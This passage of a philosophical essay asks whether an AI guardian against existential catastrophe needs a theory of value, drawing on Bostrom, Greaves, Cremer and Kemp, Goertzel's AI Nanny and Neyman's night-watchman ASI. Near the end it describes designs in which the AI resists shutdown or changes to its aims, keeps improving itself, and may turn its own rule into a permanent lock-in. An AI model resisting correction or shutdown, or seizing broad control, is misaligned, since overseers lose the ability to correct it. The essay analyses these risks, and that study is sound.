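He mentions another reason that depends less on adding up lives. A civilization that never reached maturity might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable, perhaps a billion years from now. Stagnation could then go on the list as a slow cause of extinction. But this wouldn't cover a civilization that stopped inventing things after settling a few other planets. It also seems an odd reason to interfere with anyone today, since people would have nearly a billion years to change their minds.

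Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it strange to count stagnation as a catastrophe. On Bostrom's definition, a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. They have a similar complaint about Ord, who also counts the permanent collapse of civilization, meaning a return to life without farming, as an existential catastrophe. They find it unclear why someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality should abhor that future.

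They do credit Bostrom with being open about his values. When a definition refers only to "value" or "potential", readers, and sometimes even its author, can miss the assumptions behind it. A descriptive mandate could make this worse. "Ensure that humanity reaches technological maturity" sounds like an engineering target, and a guardian could apply it without ever judging one future better than another, but it would still be enforcing a particular view of what humanity is for.

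Cremer and Kemp recommend separating these subjects. Scientists would study the causes and probability of human extinction and global catastrophes. A different field, which they call existential ethics, would study how good or bad different forms of society are. A guardian would then have a narrow mandate to prevent extinction and perhaps a few other measurable disasters. Two words in the usual definition of extinction need care, even though such a mandate looks value-free.

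One term is "premature", for which Bostrom's test is descriptive: whether extinction comes before technological maturity. By that test, a civilization that died out soon after reaching maturity would not have gone extinct prematurely. Bostrom would presumably count this as subsequent ruination, which a narrow mandate would leave out. The guardian's makers could instead define extinction as premature if it comes before physics makes it unavoidable. The guardian would then have to stop people who had lived for a trillion years and decided, after careful thought, to end their civilization. Bostrom writes in another footnote that humanity should ideally be able to make that choice, but he warns against making it before people are wise enough. To allow this exception, the guardian would have to judge whether they were wise enough.

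Bostrom uses the other word, "humanity", for Earth-originating intelligent life, and by "intelligent" he means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Machines with no conscious experience could presumably develop all of these. If such machines killed all humans and continued to do physics, a guardian that applied his definition of extinction literally would conclude that humanity had survived. Under his full scheme, this outcome would be a flawed realization, but a narrow mandate would not cover that class.

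Greaves avoids this by adding "sentient", since she thinks humans matter so much partly because of their high capacity for well-being. But she notes that if the unconscious machines then created many happy beings of some other kind, their takeover might not have been a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp would rather study *Homo sapiens*, whose members already exist and can say what they want. A biologist could apply that definition without a theory of value, but a guardian that applied it might have to stop people from redesigning their own biology, because their descendants might no longer count as human. Bostrom thinks permanently closing off such changes could itself be an existential catastrophe.

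Writing an extinction mandate therefore requires value judgments, but a machine can apply it mostly by checking facts. The makers have to decide who counts as humanity and when it would be too soon for humanity to die out. They also have to decide that preventing extinction takes priority over almost everything else, though some moral views imply otherwise. After that, the guardian can work like the hospital alarm. The argument applies to the broad mandate, which requires the guardian to prevent *any* drastic loss, including kinds that its makers never thought of. It doesn't show that a guardian against extinction alone needs its own standard of value.

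### New cases

A guardian that lasted for centuries would be bound to encounter such cases. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, an AI researcher, uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when the concepts behind an AI's goals break down. One of his examples is the ether, the substance that physicists once believed carried light waves. If an engineer in 1880 had built a machine to keep the ether undisturbed, physicists would later have found that its goal referred to nothing.

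Ordinary words such as "person" can also break down. *Value-laden* imagines programmers who train an AI to recognise people but forget to include a cryonically suspended brain, frozen in the hope of later revival. By most simple measures, the brain is more like a rock than like a living woman, so the AI might very confidently classify it as safe to destroy. The programmers would want the AI to be careful, because the brain might belong to someone who could live again. But that consideration played no part in their examples, so the AI could not have learned it from them.

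Something similar could happen with "population". In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) says that once the technology exists, he would like to live on as several copies, some of which would fuse with other minds. Suppose everybody willingly fused with others until the Earth had a single enormous mind and no separate people. A guardian told to prevent large falls in population would treat this as worse than any war in history, while one told to prevent killing might allow it. Deciding whether it was a loss of potential would require deciding whether it matters that people live separate lives, which the makers may never have thought about when they wrote "population".

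An AI trained on enormous amounts of human writing would probably know a lot about what people care about. It might correctly guess that its makers would want it to protect the frozen brain. This knowledge would make the guardian more likely to handle new cases well, but it doesn't refute the argument, because an AI that can extend human values to a case nobody has discussed has already acquired a working standard of value.

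The makers could avoid the problem by telling the guardian to ignore any event their list didn't cover, but then its mandate would be narrow. They could also have it refer new cases to people, and if that worked, it would not have to sort them itself. Otherwise, a guardian with a broad mandate needs a standard of value.

### How much of a theory the guardian needs

Standards of value differ in how finely they distinguish between futures. The simplest would roughly separate dismal futures from acceptable ones. A partial ranking would also rank some of the futures within each group. A complete theory would rank every possible future against every other, and perhaps measure how much better one is than another.

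The premises concern sorting events into two groups, so they directly support only the rough line. A doctor can tell that one patient is dying and another has a cold without being able to rank every possible state of health. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, uses a similar two-way division. The rule is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, and it doesn't rank the OK outcomes.

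Even this line may be harder to draw than it looks. In Bostrom's sense of "dismal", a future could be pleasant for everyone in it and still be dismal because something far better was possible. To recognise such a future, the guardian would need some idea of how good the best futures are, as well as how bad the worst ones are. A line around futures in which most people are miserable would be much easier to draw, but it would leave out many of the losses that the broad mandate is supposed to cover.

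To deal with uncertainty, the guardian also needs to know roughly how much each possible future is worth. Suppose again that the future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and alpha is 0.5. If a takeover leaves an equal chance of a future worth 60 and one worth 30, the expected value is 45. The loss is 55, which is enough to count. If the better future were worth 95 instead, the expected value would be 62.5 and the loss would be only 37.5, which is not enough. A guardian that knew only whether each future was above or below the line at 50 could not distinguish the two takeovers, because both leave an even chance of an acceptable future and a dismal one.

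This would rarely matter if nearly all futures were close to 0 or close to 100. The guardian would then only need to estimate the probability of ending up on the right side of the line. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of *Beyond Existential Risk*, claims that Bostrom's rule implicitly assumes this split, which the full paper rejects. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the summary doubts that Bostrom assumed anything so strong and finds a weaker version more plausible, in which most lock-ins that would move humanity away from the best outcomes would leave worlds less than 10 per cent as good. If so, a rough line would correctly sort most of the lock-ins a guardian might face. But the commenter offers this as an intuition, and whether a world is less than 10 per cent as good depends on the theory of value used.

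A guardian might also have to choose between catastrophes. Bostrom mentions that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. If the guardian could stop either a permanent dictatorship or a permanent collapse but not both, a line that put both in the dismal group wouldn't help it choose. The guardian would need at least a partial ranking. This conclusion requires an assumption beyond the four premises, that the guardian will sometimes face such choices. That seems safe to assume for a machine meant to police the whole world for centuries.

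The guardian doesn't need a complete theory of value. It doesn't have to know whether a galaxy full of poets would be better than one full of mathematicians, as long as both are clearly acceptable and neither is only a small part of what was possible.

In their 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon went further and suggested that building a safe nanny AI of the kind Goertzel proposed would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a "Friendly AI". This was the usual name at the time for a superintelligent machine that would act on human values and keep doing so as it improved itself.

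Goertzel had already considered the objection that a nanny would be even harder to build than a Friendly AI, and found it wholly implausible. He thought the hardest part of building a Friendly AI was making sure it kept its goals while it rewrote itself into something vastly more intelligent. His nanny would have a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence and would have to hand over power within 200 years. In the meantime, it would help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, stop anyone from developing technologies that threatened its work, and avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.

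That answer is reasonable for keeping goals stable, but choosing the right goals is a separate problem. Goertzel admits nobody could specify the nanny's goals precisely, and he calls this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". His partial solution is to tell the machine to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest it has misunderstood its goals, though he concedes it might misunderstand that instruction too.

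Muehlhauser and Salamon are probably right that a guardian would need much of what a Friendly AI needs, because both have to understand their instructions as their makers meant them. But the four premises don't show that a guardian needs as much of a theory of value as a Friendly AI does. A Friendly AI trying to bring about a very good future would have to compare good futures with each other, while a guardian could leave most of those comparisons to people.

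The guardian might not have to agree with its standard either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who reject the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" can still use it in scare quotes, without condemning anything. Even if McDowell is right that applying the word to new cases requires understanding the outlook behind it, they don't have to share that outlook. For example, an atheist customs officer in a religious country could become very good at spotting blasphemous books. Similarly, a guardian could predict which futures its makers would call dismal without having its own opinion about which ones are.

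So the premises support the claim that the guardian must use a standard of value, but not that it must endorse one. The distinction might matter a lot to the guardian's makers, since a machine that was only trying to predict their judgements might be easier to correct. It would matter less to everyone else, because the guardian would enforce the standard on them whether or not it endorsed it. And in some new cases the makers would have no settled judgement for the guardian to predict. They might be horrified when they first heard of the single enormous mind but favour it after a year of argument, and the guardian could not determine from facts about their psychology which reaction to follow.

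## Futures on which theories of value disagree

Serious theories of value differ much more over which futures are dismal and which are acceptable if people, or something like people, survive than if they don't. If the theories all classified futures the same way, the guardian's makers could use any of them and few people would complain.

Four views illustrate how theories of value disagree about the future. Total utilitarians think the best future is the one with the largest sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives. On a person-affecting view, one future is worse than another only if it is worse for some particular person, and people who never exist miss nothing. On a suffering-focused view, reducing suffering matters far more than adding happiness. On the fourth view, human life is valuable as it is, with ordinary birth, ageing and death, and should be protected from redesign.

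Now take five permanent futures:

- People have fewer and fewer children until machines without consciousness have replaced them. Nobody dies early.
- The world's governments ban any alteration of human nature, including the copying of minds into computers.
- A billion contented people live on Earth, and their descendants never expand or invent anything important.
- A rich civilization looks after its people superbly and leaves wild animals to starve and to eat each other.
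- A vast population lives lives that are only just worth living.

The table compares each of these futures with a large, advanced civilization that alters its own biology as it likes and in which most lives go very well. Each view comes in many versions, so some of its supporters would disagree with an entry.

| Future | Total utilitarian | Person-affecting | Suffering-focused | Unaltered human life |
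|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious machines replace people | Catastrophe | Acceptable, if people alive now lose nothing | Acceptable, perhaps ideal | Catastrophe |
| Permanent ban on altering human nature | Catastrophe | Catastrophe only if it greatly shortens present people's lives | Depends on whether alteration would reduce suffering | Success |
| Small, contented Earth | Catastrophe | Catastrophe only if progress would have greatly lengthened present people's lives | Good | Good, unless the contentment comes from drugs |
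| Rich civilization, suffering wild animals | Depends on the numbers | Acceptable, unless animals count | Catastrophe | Acceptable |
| Vast population, lives barely worth living | Possibly excellent | Acceptable, if present people lose nothing | Depends on how much pain the lives contain | Probably a catastrophe |

At least two theories disagree about each future in the table. A guardian built on one theory would use force to prevent futures that a guardian built on another would leave alone or even defend.

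### The verdicts that need explaining

Someone with a person-affecting view has reason to care whether civilization ever reaches its technological limits if she expects that medicine could greatly extend the lives of people alive today. Bostrom points out that minds running on computers, or in bodies that technology could keep repairing, might live for as long as they had resources. If a woman alive today could live for a million years, the small, contented Earth would deprive her of nearly all of that life, but she would lose nothing if she could expect at most eighty or ninety years anyway.

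The suffering-focused verdict on the machines follows directly from the view, because machines without consciousness can't suffer, though many people will find it monstrous. Greaves notes that people who give suffering a very strong priority are less likely to think that premature human extinction would be bad at all. A guardian with their theory might not try to prevent extinction, although everybody assumed it would. Greaves expects, though, that even these people would count some outcomes as existential catastrophes, such as a totalitarian takeover that technology made permanent.

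A total utilitarian can call the small Earth a catastrophe even if life there is good, because it falls so far short of what was possible. A contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best one could still be wildly better than the world today, and all its joy would be real. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard a near-ideal future would be to reach, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) estimate that humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value simply adds up, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve one 20-billionth of the value it could have, and a strict total utilitarian would have to call that a catastrophe too.

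Total utilitarians can disagree about the wild animals. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* gives the spread of suffering wildlife across the universe as an example of a future worse than nothing. Other total utilitarians would expect enough happy people to outweigh the animals. They share a theory of value, but to settle the disagreement they would need to know how many animals there will be and how much each one feels. Defining the loss as a loss of *humanity's* potential doesn't exclude the animals. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord says he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. He adds that the value of what they do depends partly on its effects on other creatures. If a guardian made people redesign every ecosystem to remove the suffering, many environmentalists would regard that as the catastrophe.

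The vast population is a standard problem in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. Suppose one population has ten billion people with lives worth 80 each, and another has a trillion people with lives worth 1 each. The totals are 800 billion and 1,000 billion, so a total utilitarian prefers the larger population. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this sort of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

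One way to avoid it is a critical-level view, on which a life adds value only to the extent that it exceeds some positive level, and subtracts value if it falls short. With the level at 5, the ten billion are worth 750 billion and the trillion are worth minus 4,000 billion. So a small change to total utilitarianism makes the future it ranked higher worse than having no people at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the same change could give a negative value to a future full of happy but very short-lived digital minds, such as programs that run for a single task and then shut down.

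### Altering human nature

People disagree most directly about the ban, which Bostrom says "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". He estimates that the future could hold at least 10<sup>34</sup> years of human life, or at least 10<sup>54</sup> years of experience if future minds mostly run on computers. By these estimates, a ban that covers those minds would leave humanity with about one part in 10<sup>20</sup> of the years it could have had.

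The political scientist Francis Fukuyama fears the transformation itself. When *Foreign Policy* asked eight thinkers to name the world's most dangerous idea, he chose transhumanism, the movement to free people from their biological limits. In *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama (2004) argues that equal rights depend on the belief that everyone shares a human essence, which matters more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. He asks what rights people would claim over everyone else if they changed that essence in themselves. He also doubts that anybody could safely remove the bad parts of human nature, because he thinks the good parts depend on them, as love depends on jealousy.

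In a reply with the same main title, *Transhumanism*, Bostrom (2004) objects that a conscious visitor from space who could act morally would have moral standing without any human essence. If "essence" only means the capacity for moral agency, longer lives and better memories wouldn't remove it. This is a good answer to the claim that altered people would destroy the basis of equal rights. It does less to address the political worry, because people with equal legal rights can still have very unequal power.

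In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, published in The New Atlantis, the bioethicist Leon Kass questions human enhancement without appealing to rights. Turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanizing, and Kass thinks that trying to turn him into "more than a man" might be too. Much of what he values is activity that people understand and carry out for themselves, and a drug that removed fear wouldn't make anyone courageous. But Kass also admits that nature's gifts include smallpox and malaria, so being natural doesn't make something worth keeping. On his account, human nature deserves protection only if there is something good or dignified about features such as natural procreation, mortality, and the rise and decline of a life, and biology can't settle whether there is.

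A guardian also could not settle the disagreement by asking the people affected. Kass warns that people who came to see their altered nature as normal would have forgotten what they had lost. Someone on Bostrom's side could raise a similar objection about people living under the ban, since they would never have felt whatever an altered mind can feel.

In preventing what it counts as a catastrophe, a guardian that uses Bostrom's standard could cause one by Kass's standard, and vice versa. If the governments were about to sign the ban, with machines to enforce it for ever, the guardian using Bostrom's standard would have to stop them. If there were no ban and the last unaltered families were about to disappear, the guardian using Kass's standard would have to step in, and any lasting remedy would look a lot like the ban.

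One compromise, which Bostrom favors, is to let individuals choose whether to be altered. But Fukuyama asks whether anyone could realistically stay behind once others had moved ahead, and Kass expects that practices that are allowed and widespread may become effectively compulsory. A guardian could set aside a planet for unaltered people. With billions of galaxies available, a total utilitarian would lose almost nothing, but this would protect only part of what Kass cares about, because he also cares what happens to everyone else.

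### Whether the definitions take sides

Cremer and Kemp argue that researchers of existential risk took a side in this dispute from the start. They describe a "techno-utopian approach" that rests on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that in some situations people may be obliged to choose whatever they expect to be best for the long-run future. They say that Bostrom's early papers defined existential risk in these terms, and that the best-known later books have kept the vision even when their definitions sound neutral.

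Cremer and Kemp's evidence that few people share this vision is suggestive at best. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, and total utilitarians can only be some of those. They also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were male, but this shows only who joined the association. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked, and that an unpopular view could still be true. But even if the view is true, its unpopularity matters for an AI guardian, because the guardian would enforce it on everyone who rejected it.

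The best reply is that the more general definitions don't specify a theory of value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean whatever we care about, so Kass could adopt their definition and count the transformation of human nature as the catastrophe. Bostrom does build technological maturity into his classes, but he presents adding up lives as a simplifying assumption and mentions several other reasons for concern. One comes from the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project. The project includes the search for justice and knowledge, particular cultural traditions, and the hope that our grandchildren will have grandchildren of their own. An existential catastrophe would end it or drastically limit it.

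This is a fair defence of the definitions based on expected value, but a weaker one of Bostrom's four classes. Adams's view gives a clear reason to prevent extinction, but much less support for Bostrom's verdict on stagnation. People on the small, contented Earth would have to give up much of the search for scientific knowledge, but could carry on nearly all the rest of the project for a billion years. The defence also doesn't help the guardian's makers, because whoever supplies the missing theory of value chooses which column of the table the guardian will follow.

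### How often the theories would disagree

The five futures are hand-picked, so the table can't show how common such disagreements would be. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe many other cases. Digital minds might have too few rights and live as property, or they might have full voting rights, multiply quickly and end up controlling how society is run. Other solar systems might go to whoever grabbed them first, or be divided equally among everyone alive at the time, including people who would waste them. Any widespread settlement of other stars would be a catastrophe on some environmentalist and suffering-focused views, while on other views keeping the cosmos as a nature preserve would waste most of its potential. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that "there is often no safe option" that would guarantee a great outcome on most reasonable moral views.

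They also observe that people with many different moral views already regard the world as a moral catastrophe. Many religious believers think most people follow the wrong faith or none. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year. Cosmopolitans, who think borders shouldn't limit moral concern, point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. Socialists point to capitalism. If someone made today's arrangements permanent, each of these groups could say humanity had lost much of its potential. Yet some of their remedies would appal the other groups.

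A list of possible mistakes doesn't show how often a guardian would face them. Moorhouse and MacAskill also set a demanding standard by asking which futures would achieve most of the value of the best feasible one, and a guardian with a high alpha could tolerate many that don't. But they think people could begin settling space within years or decades if AI speeds up industry enough, and that decisions about who owns the stars might be very hard to reverse. Even if a guardian spent most of its time on plagues and wars, a few judgements of this kind could matter more than all the rest of its work.

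### Very good or nearly worthless

A rough theory of value might still be enough if nearly all futures were either very good or nearly worthless, a claim that *Beyond Existential Risk* calls Dichotomy. More precisely, Dichotomy says that the possible values of the future form two clusters, one near zero and one very high, with little probability in between, and that nothing anyone does could move the outcome outside them. The paper considers three defences of Dichotomy and finds them all inadequate.

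One defence is that decent societies will keep improving. A civilization good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might go on to achieve 90 per cent, partly because it could grow richer. Suppose a person's satisfaction equals 100 ln(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on doing good. Once *x* reaches 100, spending another unit on themselves adds less satisfaction than spending it on doing good. With 200 units they give away half, and with a million they give away 99.99 per cent. Our descendants might be so rich that even weak moral motives would lead them to spend nearly all their resources on doing good.

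But those motives might not lead to anything good. People could spend the surplus on endless temples to their god, or collect star systems as a hobby. A permanent dictator could learn what was valuable and not care, or could avoid hearing any argument that might change their mind.

Another defence is that value has a ceiling. The paper describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free and wonderfully happy, in a world without war where nature has recovered. Hardly anyone would swap a guarantee of this for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. That may be because the utopia is already close to the best possible future, in which case a wide variety of good futures would have nearly as much value as the best one. This defence works only if the ceiling happens to be low enough for most surviving civilizations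 to get close to it, but high enough that the present world hasn't already done so.

The more serious problem is that there seems to be no limit to how bad a future can be. A hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad, and roughly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems are within reach. If happy people around one star nearly reach the upper limit on value, a universe full of misery would be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the best future is good. If the chance of such a universe were greater than about one in 10<sup>22</sup>, humanity's survival would be bad in expectation, and a guardian with this theory might decide to let humanity die out.

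The remaining defence is that the best use of resources may be so much better than the others that they hardly matter. If hedonism is true, for instance, some arrangement of matter presumably produces the most pleasure from a given amount of energy. The paper calls whatever produces the most value "valorium". On this view, a society that did almost anything other than fill the universe with valorium would achieve next to nothing by comparison. The paper's test is whether the other worthwhile things people are likely to do would average less than a thousandth of the value of the best use.

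There is little evidence on this. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but twice is far less than a thousand times. A thought experiment points the other way. One option is ten years as good as the best experiences of your life, and the other is three days of the best possible experience followed by nearly ten years of feeling nothing much either way. Three days is about a thousandth of ten years, so the second option would be better if the best possible experience were well over a thousand times as good, yet it doesn't seem obviously better. That may only reflect a lack of imagination, and the paper leaves the question open.

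Even if valorium exists, people might divide space among groups with different values. If the groups that make valorium control 30 per cent of the resources, the future is worth about 30 per cent of the best one, which puts it in the middle of the supposed gap. This seems the most damaging objection, because it requires only that people go on disagreeing and that no group wins outright. Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Someone unsure whether the values of possible futures form two clusters or are spread evenly should expect a fair number of futures to land in the middle. One could reply that much more is at stake if there are two clusters, but that requires comparing amounts of value across rival theories, and philosophers have no agreed way to do this.

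Even if Dichotomy is true, so that each theory of value has a clear line between good and worthless futures, the theories can still put the same future on opposite sides. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no meaningful autonomy and never grow. A hedonist might consider this close to ideal, while someone who thinks that knowledge, friendship and achievement are also good in themselves might consider it almost worthless. Their judgments could reverse if the future instead contained people who worked, learned and loved each other, because the hedonist would see a huge waste of resources that could have gone into bliss.

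Moorhouse and MacAskill use a simple model to show how one flaw can remove most of a future's value. They treat that value as the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on a fifth is worth only about 0.03, although its average score is 0.73. People who include different factors in the product will therefore disagree about which futures are ruined.

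The hedonist and the critic might split the stars equally. Both would then value the future at about half of their ideal, which is much better than losing everything. But this future lies between the two clusters, and Dichotomy implies that almost no futures can lie there. If Dichotomy is true, this compromise is hardly ever available, and the guardian has to treat one side's ideal as a catastrophe.

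## How judging futures can turn a guardian into a ruler

A guardian that must prevent every drastic loss of potential has a reason to care about what children learn at school, how fast science advances and who wins an election, because almost anything can make the long-term future better or worse. The guardian might use its standard for judging futures only to decide when to step in, much as a restaurant inspector has a standard for dangerous kitchens but no say over the menu. But the inspector's job stays small because only a few things make a kitchen dangerous, and most of them are in the kitchen.

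### Progress as a duty

If permanent stagnation is an existential catastrophe, as it is on Bostrom's definition, a guardian has to do more than stop attacks. Imagine a peaceful world whose voters cut the research budget every year because they would rather have longer holidays. If the guardian forecasts that they will never change their minds, it has to start acting as a government, for example by funding laboratories itself, changing what schools teach or overruling the budget.

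Cremer and Kemp find this duty in the techno-utopian approach they criticize. On that approach, failing to realize humanity's potential is an existential catastrophe, and people have an overwhelming moral obligation to avoid it, including through "exceptional actions". Similarly, Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that Bostrom's definition compares humanity's future with the most optimistic one within reach, so "failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe". A guardian using that definition would have to make very good things happen as well as stop very bad ones.

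Cotton-Barratt and Ord find it more natural to think about events than about non-events. If life never begins on a planet where it might have, they would rather call this a missed eucatastrophe than a catastrophe lasting billions of years. The guardian's makers could likewise limit its mandate to events. In Greaves's example, founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet counts as an event, but never founding one does not. A guardian with this limit could leave the holidaymakers alone.

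The limit is loose, though. Greaves adds that an event that made settlement much less likely could still be a catastrophe. A permanent ban on rockets would qualify, and so might a budget vote after which the last rocket engineers retired, if nobody could ever recover their knowledge. How much of the duty remains depends on how finely the guardian divides history into events.

### Politics as a slow threat

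A permanent dictatorship could begin with an ordinary seizure of power. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, a dictator secures power for only ten years, but uses that time to find ways of staying for another twenty. In those twenty years the regime develops artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can, and uses it to make itself permanent. According to the paper, whether today's most powerful countries remain democratic might also affect the future indefinitely, so a guardian would have a reason to take an interest in their elections.

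Setting a high threshold for catastrophe doesn't remove that reason. Suppose the future is worth 100, or 5 under a permanent dictatorship, and an election result raises the chance of the dictatorship from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. Expected value falls from 99.05 to 97.15, a loss of about 2 per cent, which is far too small to make the election result an existential catastrophe. But the dictatorship would be one, so the guardian has to prevent it, and the election result is one of its possible causes. The threshold limits which events count as catastrophes, but the guardian may still act against any of their causes, and the early ones are often the easiest to remove.

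One answer is that a sufficiently powerful guardian could wait. It could let the dictator rule for 29 years and step in only when the regime was about to switch on the machines that would make it permanent. Until then, people would suffer, as they do under dictators now, but the guardian would stay out of their politics. This seems right for any threat with a recognisable last step.

People might gradually hand decisions to AI systems until nobody understood enough to take them back. A reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* names this process, gradual disempowerment, as a catastrophe that could still happen under an AI peacekeeper. The same reader worries that one great power could use superintelligent propaganda to disrupt the other's culture. The peacekeeper could try to prevent that, but it would have to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence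 in sermons, advertisements and campaign speeches, and the reader fears that getting this slightly wrong could itself cause a lock-in.

### Preventing a loss by promoting a gain

A simple model from Greaves shows how guarding something can become the same job as improving it. In the model, S is a development that would make the future far better, though even without S the future would be far better than extinction. Greaves gives no numbers, so suppose the future is worth 100 with S, 5 without it and 0 if humanity goes extinct, and that S has an even chance of happening.

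Expected value now = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 5 = 52.5

Expected value rises from 52.5 to 100 if S happens and falls to 5 if S fails, a change of 47.5 either way. That loss is slightly more than 90 per cent of 52.5, so the failure of S is an existential catastrophe even with alpha at 0.9. The gain nearly doubles the expected value of the future, so S is an existential eucatastrophe.

Suppose a machine could raise the chance of S from 50 to 60 per cent. The chance of losing S would fall from 50 to 40 per cent, and expected value would rise by 9.5. A sovereign told to bring about the gain and a guardian told to prevent the loss would have the same reason to do this. Greaves's examples of possible future eucatastrophes include human enhancement. If enhancement counted as a eucatastrophe under the guardian's theory of value, the guardian might have to campaign for it to prevent the catastrophe of people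 deciding against it.

Greaves points out that the equivalence depends on the starting probability. If S were already 99 per cent likely, expected value would be 99.05. Losing S would remove 94.05 of that, while making it certain would add only 0.95. The guardian would be protecting something close to the status quo, which is what most people imagine a guardian doing. If S were only 1 per cent likely, expected value would be 5.95, and losing S would remove only 0.95, so a guardian would not have to pursue S, although a sovereign would have every reason to.

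The last case has the same numbers as the dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of escape. A guardian switched on the day before the takeover would have to stop it, while one switched on the day after could leave the dictator in place, because most of the loss would already have happened. So guardians and sovereigns differ most when the future is nearly settled and least when two very different futures are both likely, which is when people would most want a guardian.

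Distinguishing events from non-events can also break the equivalence, since people might forgo enhancement without ever voting on it. The two machines would also differ once S was secure, because the guardian could stop there, while the sovereign would go on to check whether a future worth 100 could be worth 110.

### When the guardian is the lock-in

Digital agents can copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places and reload an original version to check that their goals haven't changed. For these reasons, *Beyond Existential Risk* predicts that an AI could keep a constitution in force indefinitely. A guardian would need the same abilities to stop an enemy from corrupting it, but they could also make its own rule the kind of permanent restriction it is supposed to prevent.

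To judge whether its rule is a catastrophe, the guardian has to compare the future under its rule with the future without it, and its own standard of value determines the answer. A guardian that valued safety far above political freedom would conclude that its rule was harmless. One that valued freedom more might conclude that it should switch itself off, and would then have to weigh that against the plagues and wars it had been preventing.

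The guardian could avoid this choice by making life under its rule so good that the rule was no great loss. But it would then be governing, because it would have to look after whatever its standard counted as good, perhaps education, family life or the arts. This way of becoming a ruler may be the hardest to prevent, because it comes from the guardian's power and permanence and doesn't depend on any particular task in its mandate.

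A reader of Neyman's proposal objects that a global body with a monopoly on violence is "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism". Neyman's intuition is that creating the machine need not itself be a major lock-in, because its role is limited. To a first approximation it just keeps the peace, and it doesn't decide who gets the universe. He grants that a badly written mandate could still lock things in. If it named the United States and China, for example, they might keep special powers long after hardly anyone lived there, as if an old treaty still gave the Vatican great power today. Whether the role is limited depends on what the machine has to do.

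### The nanny's tasks

Goertzel wanted his AI Nanny to hold back the Singularity, a transformation of the world by runaway technological progress, until people had worked out what kind of Singularity they wanted. The nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to powerful surveillance systems worldwide and control an enormous number of robots, including service robots and teachers. It would also be linked to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems.

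None of the seven goals on his list is simply to prevent catastrophes. The closest is to stop technologies that would threaten the nanny's other work, such as ending disease, involuntary death and scarcity. The nanny would stop someone from designing a killer virus because the virus would interfere with its work on health. For the same reason, it might stop an invention that made housing scarce.

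Pursuing these goals would involve the AI in many ordinary government decisions. To end a housing shortage, somebody has to decide where to build the houses and what happens to the farms already there. Abolishing involuntary death means deciding which deaths are voluntary, including, for instance, whether a man's death is voluntary if he refuses a blood transfusion because of his religion.

Goertzel put health and prosperity on the list from the start, and no theory of existential risk led him to do so. They would also make the nanny's rule easier to bear. He considers the objection that people might learn how to create a safe Singularity after 20 years and then have to wait another 180. He answers that if the nanny is working well, they won't die in the interim and will be "having a pretty good time". Anyone else who planned to put a machine in charge for two centuries would probably want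 to be able to give people the same assurance.

### The night watchman's tasks

Neyman starts from a much smaller job. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, and "night watchman" comes from the night-watchman state, an idea popularized by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Such a state only protects people from violence and theft and preserves its monopoly on force. Neyman's machine would do something similar among countries. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the machine would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would also stop genocide and large-scale bioterrorism but leave ordinary murders to the police.

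To keep the peace, the night watchman also has to observe the world closely enough to spot threats, stop or audit any training run that might produce a rival, and resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims unless they follow procedures agreed in advance. Because blocking rivals could hold back AI for everybody, it has to keep improving itself so that it can safely allow other AIs to become more capable. Neyman suggests that it could earn the resources for this in the world economy. An AI meant only to keep the peace might therefore become the world's leading AI developer and one of its larger businesses.

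The night watchman must also prevent premature claims to space. Neyman imagines a treaty in 1700 in which England gave the other major powers parts of Canada in exchange for all of the Milky Way except Earth. He thinks people today should regard this treaty as illegitimate, because the powers of 1700 did not represent people alive now or in the future and had no idea how much they were giving up. Similarly, if Singapore bought a large part of the reachable universe and sent out probes to colonize it, the night watchman should stop the probes. Neyman hasn't worked out when such claims should become valid.

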